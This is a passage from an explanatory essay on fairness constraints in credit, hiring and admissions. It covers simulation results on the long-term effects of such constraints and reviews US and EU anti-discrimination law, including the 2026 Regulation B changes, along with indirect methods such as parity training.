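Valdrighi and colleagues show that a constraint can reduce the bank's later losses, whereas in most of the analysis so far it costs the bank money. In their model, a bank chooses a policy using today's applicants, makes its loans, and then applies the same policy after the applicants' scores have changed. Scores change as in the one-round model, except that a refusal can also lower them.

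Consider an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point. The bank expects to gain nothing from lending today, so it loses nothing either. If it refuses, the applicant comes back no more creditworthy than before. If it lends and the borrower repays, the next loan to that person is profitable. If the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse next time. With p* as the break-even point and p⁺ as the chance of repaying after a successful first loan, the expected gain is

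loss on a default × (p⁺ − p*).

If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, the lender breaks even on a borrower with a 0.8 chance of repaying. If repaying the first loan raises that borrower's chance to 0.85, the first loan also adds 0.2 in expected profit from the next one.

The same reasoning applies to people slightly below break-even. Suppose an applicant has a 0.78 chance of repaying, and repaying would raise it to 0.83. The bank expects to lose 0.10 on the first loan, but it has a 0.78 chance of gaining a customer on whom it expects to earn 0.15. That chance is worth 0.117, so the loan is profitable overall. Lending to someone with a 0.75 chance is not profitable, because the bank expects to lose 0.25 on the first loan and then, if it is repaid, only to break even.

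Valdrighi and colleagues weight the bank's loss by 1 − λ and unfairness by λ. They call a value of λ dominated if a higher value would have reduced either the bank's loss or unfairness, without increasing the other, after the scores changed. They prove that small values of λ are dominated if unfairness is measured as the burden on the worse-off group and the bank's loss on applicants in group A is lower when it lends at break-even than when it refuses them. Under these conditions, a bank that ignores fairness does worse than it could have done with a fairer policy.

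### Raising one group or equalising both

This result depends on how the bank measures fairness. A Rawlsian bank, which looks only at the group with more refusals, has no reason to refuse more people in B. An egalitarian bank can also close the gap by raising B's cut-off, but it then loses profitable customers in B and the profit on their later loans. The fairer policy is still better only if the gain from A exceeds that loss and A doesn't overtake B so far that a gap opens in the other direction.

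In the simulation on the 2003 credit data, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns. They also assumed that repayment raises a score by 75 points, refusal lowers it by 50, and default lowers it by 150. Most applicants were white, so the loss from refusing them was large. The Rawlsian policy kept the cut-off for white applicants near 600, while the egalitarian policy raised it to 700 when fairness had a weight of about 0.4. Under the egalitarian policy, the bank's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

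For the Rawlsian policy, they varied the reward for repayment.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for Black applicants that maximised the bank's immediate profit was about 655. The more a successful loan improves a borrower's prospects, the further below that level the bank can profitably set the cut-off. The weights mean little outside this simulation, because they depend on the units used to measure profit and refusals.

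These results leave out the bank's losses on the first round of loans, before scores change. Those losses are close to zero for applicants just below break-even but grow as the cut-off falls, so a bank that counted both rounds would stop lowering the cut-off sooner than the table suggests. How much repaying raises a score is also an assumption, and the credit-builder and South African trials found no clear rise in borrowers' scores.

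The argument applies to both groups. A bank that looks ahead would lend to people just below break-even in either group, even without a fairness rule. The argument therefore supports a constraint mainly when the bank is short-sighted and most of the customers it neglects are in the disadvantaged group.

### When accuracy improves because people default

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging a policy by its later accuracy. Under an accuracy measure, refusing someone who would have repaid is an error. If that person borrows, defaults and becomes less creditworthy, a later refusal is more likely to count as correct, so the measure improves because the borrower is worse off.

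To show this, they simulated an extreme case in which a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and scores can never rise. As the weight on fairness grew, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The bank's accuracy improved, but it never earned more on its loans under the fairer policies than under the unconstrained one.

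Equal opportunity has a similar weakness, because it counts only refusals of people who would repay. If being refused damages an applicant's prospects more than defaulting would, a bank can reduce that count by refusing people until they would no longer repay. A regulator who tracks true positive rates over time therefore needs to track base rates too.

### Fairness as an investment

Jabbari and Wang compare what fairness costs a bank over one round and over many. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the bank has made its decisions, which differs from both demographic parity and equal opportunity. They prove that closing this gap over one round can cost the bank nearly all its profit, even if the two groups start out almost identical.

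Over many rounds, the cost can almost disappear if the bank follows an "investment" policy of lending to everyone whose score is likely to rise, even those it expects to lose money on at first. Their scores drift upwards until they reach the maximum, and the bank then earns as much as it can from them. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy earned more in total than maximising profit in each round, and it also narrowed the gap.

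The proofs require strong assumptions. In one version, people who get loans must almost never default, and those with the top score must always repay. In another, the bank observes many outcomes for each person before the score changes. The bank never lends to people whose scores would probably fall, so the theorems allow a gap so large that these people never catch up.

The investment policy is also a single cut-off, set at the applicant's break-even point instead of the bank's. Jabbari and Wang therefore make a better case for lending more to everyone than for treating the groups differently. The bank also recovers its early losses only if borrowers stay. If a competitor can see their improved scores and offer them a cheaper loan, the competitor profits from the first bank's investment.

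### When people stop applying

All the lending models described so far keep the pool of applicants fixed. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets people respond to a lender's decisions by applying more or less often. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using census data in which the men start out wealthier. People in wealthier groups apply more, and each approval encourages further applications from the same group. A repaid loan adds to the borrower's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves it unchanged.

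The lender was a learning algorithm that took into account its effect on applications. In the comparison below, it was penalized for the gap between men and women in either true positive rates or average wealth.

| What the lender was penalised for | Lender's profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Gap in true positive rates | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
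| Gap in average wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The lender equalised the true positive rates early on, after which the penalty had little effect on its decisions. The constraint remained satisfied, but only among the women who still applied. Men went on applying more and ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who got a loan in a given period of the simulation peaked at between 5% and 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to at least 9%.

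Suppose a lender accepts 60% of the good borrowers who apply from each group. If half of the good borrowers in group A have stopped applying, the lender accepts only 30% of all good borrowers in that group. A regulator who looks only at applications will see no gap between the groups.

Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal wealth, even though this cost about a third of the profit. Their model favours that conclusion because in it, defaulting costs borrowers nothing, so no loan can harm them. They didn't test demographic parity, which would have the same weakness if the regulator counted only applicants. The finding about applications is more convincing, since California's ban on affirmative action had a similar effect on Black and Hispanic students.

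D'Amour and colleagues (2020) had earlier extended the one-round lending model to a simulation of many rounds with a fixed pool of applicants. Palit and colleagues report that equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group over time in that simulation, while maximising profit did not. In Palit and colleagues' own simulation, both policies left women far behind men.

### Why the models disagree

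Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about people who fail and people who are refused.

| Model | After a refusal | After a default | What does best for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Kolter | Chance of repaying moves to a fixed low level | A small loss for the group | A constraint that increases lending |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Score falls by 50 points in the main simulations | Score falls by 150 points | A lower cut-off for A, with B's unchanged |
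| Jabbari and Wang | Score stays the same | Score falls | One lower cut-off for everyone |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth stays the same, but the group misses the encouragement of an approval | Wealth stays the same | Equalising wealth |

If refusal does lasting damage and default does little, extra loans help and the constraints look good. But if default does more harm than refusal, that harm accumulates as the same loans are repeated. Sun, Cuesta-Infante and Veeramachaneni (2022), in *The Backfire Effects of Fairness Constraints*, varied this balance in a repeated version of the lending model, comparing no constraint, demographic parity, and a rule that equalised only false positive rates. Demographic parity produced the smallest difference between the groups' average changes when repayment added 150 points and default removed 75, but it produced the largest as defaults removed more points.

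The choice of measure also mattered, because in the setting where parity did best by the average, it did worst by the median. Sun and colleagues measure how differently the two groups change from their starting points, so a large disparity in their results can also mean that group A gained more than group B and caught up.

The models that predict convergence also assume that the two groups respond to acceptance and refusal in the same way and differ only in where they start. This assumption fails if one group faces any lasting disadvantage outside the institution's control. For example, if people in A earn less than people in the other group with the same score and the same loan because of discrimination at work, their repayment rates may stay lower however long the bank keeps its policy.

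The models largely agree that an institution can miss gains it would share with its applicants if it considers only its next decision. That is a reason to lend somewhat below the immediate break-even point, but it doesn't establish that selection rates or true positive rates should be equal across groups.

A regulator can tell which response is occurring by tracking the success rate of people accepted from group A. In the patronising version of the hiring example, the share of workers selected from A who are qualified falls from 48% when the rule begins to 24%. In the version where the rule ends the stereotype, that share rises from 77% to 95%. The two groups' selection rates are equal in both versions, so comparing them would not reveal the difference.

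## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful

An institution generally has to use different cut-offs for different groups to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity exactly. In the United States, a lender or employer that openly does this by race or sex usually breaks the law, and a university may not do it by race. But American law has also given institutions a reason to narrow gaps in selection rates, so some look for ways to do so without using applicants' group membership.

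### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. It includes deliberately using a stand-in for the trait, as some states once did with literacy tests to stop Black people from voting. Group-specific cut-offs are disparate treatment even when the bank means to help group A, because the bank refuses people in group B whom it would have accepted if they belonged to group A.

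Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that has unequal results and no adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers and had no demonstrated connection to job performance.

In the made-up example from the first section, a single threshold accepts 20% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap large enough to raise the question of disparate impact. The bank can answer that it loses money on average on applicants below the cut-off. A challenger would then have to find another policy that serves the bank about as well and has less unequal results. A disparate-impact claim therefore doesn't force a bank to adopt parity. Because such claims usually start from selection rates, a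 bank that equalises true positive rates could still face one.

### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race and other traits in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a credit-scoring system use age within limits, but no other protected trait. A lender therefore can't put race into the score or vary the cut-off by race.

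For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on that doctrine as far as possible. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing it from the regulation. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority opposed the change. The CFPB still adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

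The CFPB's argument depends on the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action, in phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". The Act, by contrast, only forbids a lender to "discriminate" on certain grounds. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and use *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court could accept a claim that the CFPB rejects.

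The rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Other federal agencies have also retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims.

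Lenders still have reasons to check for unequal results. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. Some states have their own rules. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, partly over the effects of its automated lending decisions on Black and Hispanic applicants. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover lending.

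The new rule also narrows the main exception that allowed something like a lower cut-off for group A. Under a "special purpose credit programme", a for-profit lender could reserve loans for a class of people who probably wouldn't have qualified under its usual standards, and it could define the class by race or sex. It may no longer define the class by race, colour, national origin or sex. The ban doesn't cover programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law, although a government programme that used race would face a constitutional challenge.

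The CFPB's changes therefore make a single threshold legally safer and group-specific thresholds harder to use.

### Hiring

American employment offices once used a form of demographic parity. In the 1980s, many reported scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. An employer who considered everyone above the 70th percentile would consider the top 30% of each group. In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences committee defended adjusting the scores. One of its reasons was essentially the argument for equal opportunity, that the test screened out a larger share of capable minority workers than of capable white ones.

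The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an executive order can stop federal agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims but can't stop workers from suing.

An employer can be liable both for a test's unequal results and for what it does to correct them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone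 has a fair chance, which leaves them more freedom to choose a different test than to change the results.

### University admission

Universities could not use fixed racial cut-offs even before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. The Court had rejected racial quotas in 1978, and in 2003 it struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. Those 20 points were a real example of the bonus λ from the section on a single threshold.

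Until 2023, a US university could count race as one factor in an individual assessment. That year, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A college may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected his or her life, if the college ties that account to a quality such as courage, but it may not use essays to recreate the programmes the Court ruled unlawful.

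Some admissions policies set a separate cut-off for each school instead of each race. Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to top students from each high school since the late 1990s. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, reserves places for the best applicants from each local middle school. A federal appeals court upheld that policy in 2023 over opponents' argument that the school board had adopted it to admit fewer Asian American students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

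### Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The rules on ethnic origin cover employment, education and services offered to the public, including loans.

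EU law, unlike US law, expressly allows member states to take "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has limited this in employment. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if it also considers each candidate's circumstances, but in 2000 the Court rejected a Swedish rule that favoured less qualified candidates from the under-represented sex. A lower cut-off for group A is closer to the Swedish rule than to a preference between equally qualified candidates. Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU law aims to reduce inequality in practice. Their argument supports measuring gaps in selection rates, but it doesn't give a private bank permission to use a different cut-off for each ethnic group.

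### Cut-offs by neighbourhood

A lender that can't use race could lower its cut-off in certain neighbourhoods, as the hypothetical lender in the Philadelphia Fed study did for lower-income areas. In the made-up example, the bank has 180 applicants from group A and 820 from group B. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in lower-income neighbourhoods, and people with the same score are equally likely to repay wherever they live.

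| Policy | A: selection rate | B: selection rate | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 20% | 50% | 223 |
| Demographic parity with a cut-off for each group | 50% | 50% | 196 |
| Lower cut-off in lower-income neighbourhoods | 44% | 56% | 177 |
| Demographic parity with a cut-off for each type of neighbourhood | 43% | 43% | 121 |

With the lower neighbourhood cut-off, the bank accepts everyone in those areas with at least a 0.7 chance of repaying. This more than halves the gap between the groups, but costs the bank more than closing the gap completely with group-specific cut-offs would. The bank makes 49 unprofitable loans to people in group B, while people in group A who live elsewhere get no help.

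To reach parity by neighbourhood, the bank also has to refuse a third of the top scorers in the other areas, about 109 people in B and two in A, all with a 0.9 chance of repaying. These figures come from an example with only three scores and extreme segregation. With less segregation, neighbourhood would be an even weaker stand-in for group.

If the bank's aim is to help people in poor areas, much of this objection disappears, because that includes poor people in group B. Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful if a lender uses it as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait, so a bank that picked neighbourhoods for their racial make-up would be at risk. Picking them for their incomes would be easier to defend, though a court could still ask whether income was the real reason.

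### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can often build several models that predict repayment about equally well but accept different people. A lender might train many versions with different variables and settings, estimate each one's profit and the gap in selection rates between racial groups, and choose the version with the smallest gap among those with close to the highest profit. The lender then applies the same model and cut-off to everyone. It uses race only to compare the models, and for most loans other than mortgages it has to estimate race, often from names and addresses.

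Disparate-impact law encourages this search, because a challenger can win by finding a model that works about as well and has less unequal results. Regulation B no longer includes that liability, so car-loan and credit-card lenders have less reason to search. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own practices, but it declined to add guidance.

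The search costs the bank little, but it can't close every gap. Two perfect predictors would accept the same people, so the more accurate models become, the less they can differ in whom they accept. The search also can't make up for the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson found among minority applicants.

Whether the search is lawful depends partly on what the lender changes. Dropping a variable that adds little accuracy and excludes many people in group A is easy to defend on business grounds, while adding a variable because it picks out members of group A looks more like using a proxy. The CFPB is wary of the whole approach because it worries that the threat of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider protected traits when they design their policies.

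### Training a model towards parity without showing it the trait

Another method builds demographic parity into the model. Training uses each person's group to adjust the model until the groups' selection rates are close, but the finished model doesn't take group as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes". These methods appear to avoid both kinds of discrimination, since the finished model treats people with the same recorded features alike and the groups' selection rates are similar.

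The model can narrow the gap only by using features that are related to group membership. If those features reveal the group exactly, a sufficiently flexible model can apply a separate cut-off to each group, which is disparate treatment in substance, though not in form. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble members of group A, whether or not they belong to it.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data. Women average 5 years' experience and men 11, and past employers hired on experience alone. Women also tend to have longer hair, which has nothing to do with the job. A model trained for parity nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men who would not have qualified under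 the old standard.

The same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model normally and another towards parity. The parity model rejected 43 applicants whom the normal model admitted. Five were women whose other features, such as country and interests, were more typical of male applicants.

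Group-specific thresholds avoid this reordering because they accept the people most likely to succeed in each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, no model trained this way can be more accurate than separate thresholds on the best available predictions. In this comparison, the open method has the advantage that it can use group membership both to predict success and to set the thresholds.

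The researchers also compared the methods on five public datasets. The table shows one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100% is parity. They chose the group thresholds so that accuracy matched that of the parity-trained model.

| Data | No constraint | Parity training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
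| Credit-card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Parity training made the gap slightly worse in two of the five cases. In the credit-card data it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, which was easy for the thresholds to match. The researchers tested only one training method, which uses an approximation and often can't reach parity. The theorem applies to all newer methods too, but these results are weak evidence of how large the differences would be with them.

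Lipton and colleagues note that their results don't directly cover equal opportunity. But the 2017 theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues does, so separate cut-offs also do at least as well as the hidden method under equal opportunity.

The hidden method may also give people bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that applicants' responses to parity training could worsen the injustice the training is meant to reduce. The model may treat a woman who applies from a field with few women more like a male applicant, and so penalise her for entering that field.

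### The case for keeping the ban

The moral case for equal treatment doesn't depend on efficiency, so it is one reason to forbid open group thresholds even if they work better than the indirect methods. The CFPB makes this case on constitutional grounds, arguing that equal protection can't mean one thing for one person and something else for another. On this view, the failings of parity training are a reason to give up the aim of parity rather than to lift the ban on group thresholds.

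Some of the CFPB's critics replied that helping one applicant needn't hurt another, because lenders, unlike colleges, don't have a fixed number of places. That is true if a lender only lowers group A's cut-off, but a bank may find it cheaper to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity by refusing good borrowers in group B.

A more practical defence is that lenders allowed to use race might use it against group A. With the 2003 credit data, a profit-maximising lender would require higher scores from Black applicants. Even a fairness constraint can work against group A, as equal opportunity did in the third case of the worked example.

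A narrower law could prevent this by allowing only lower cut-offs for disadvantaged groups. Lipton and colleagues show that group thresholds can meet this condition, so that nobody in group A loses a place because of the policy. But legislators would have to decide which groups qualify, for which decisions and for how long. Lipton and colleagues give the example of Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education but also face discrimination there. A rule based only on selection rates would treat them as the advantaged group.
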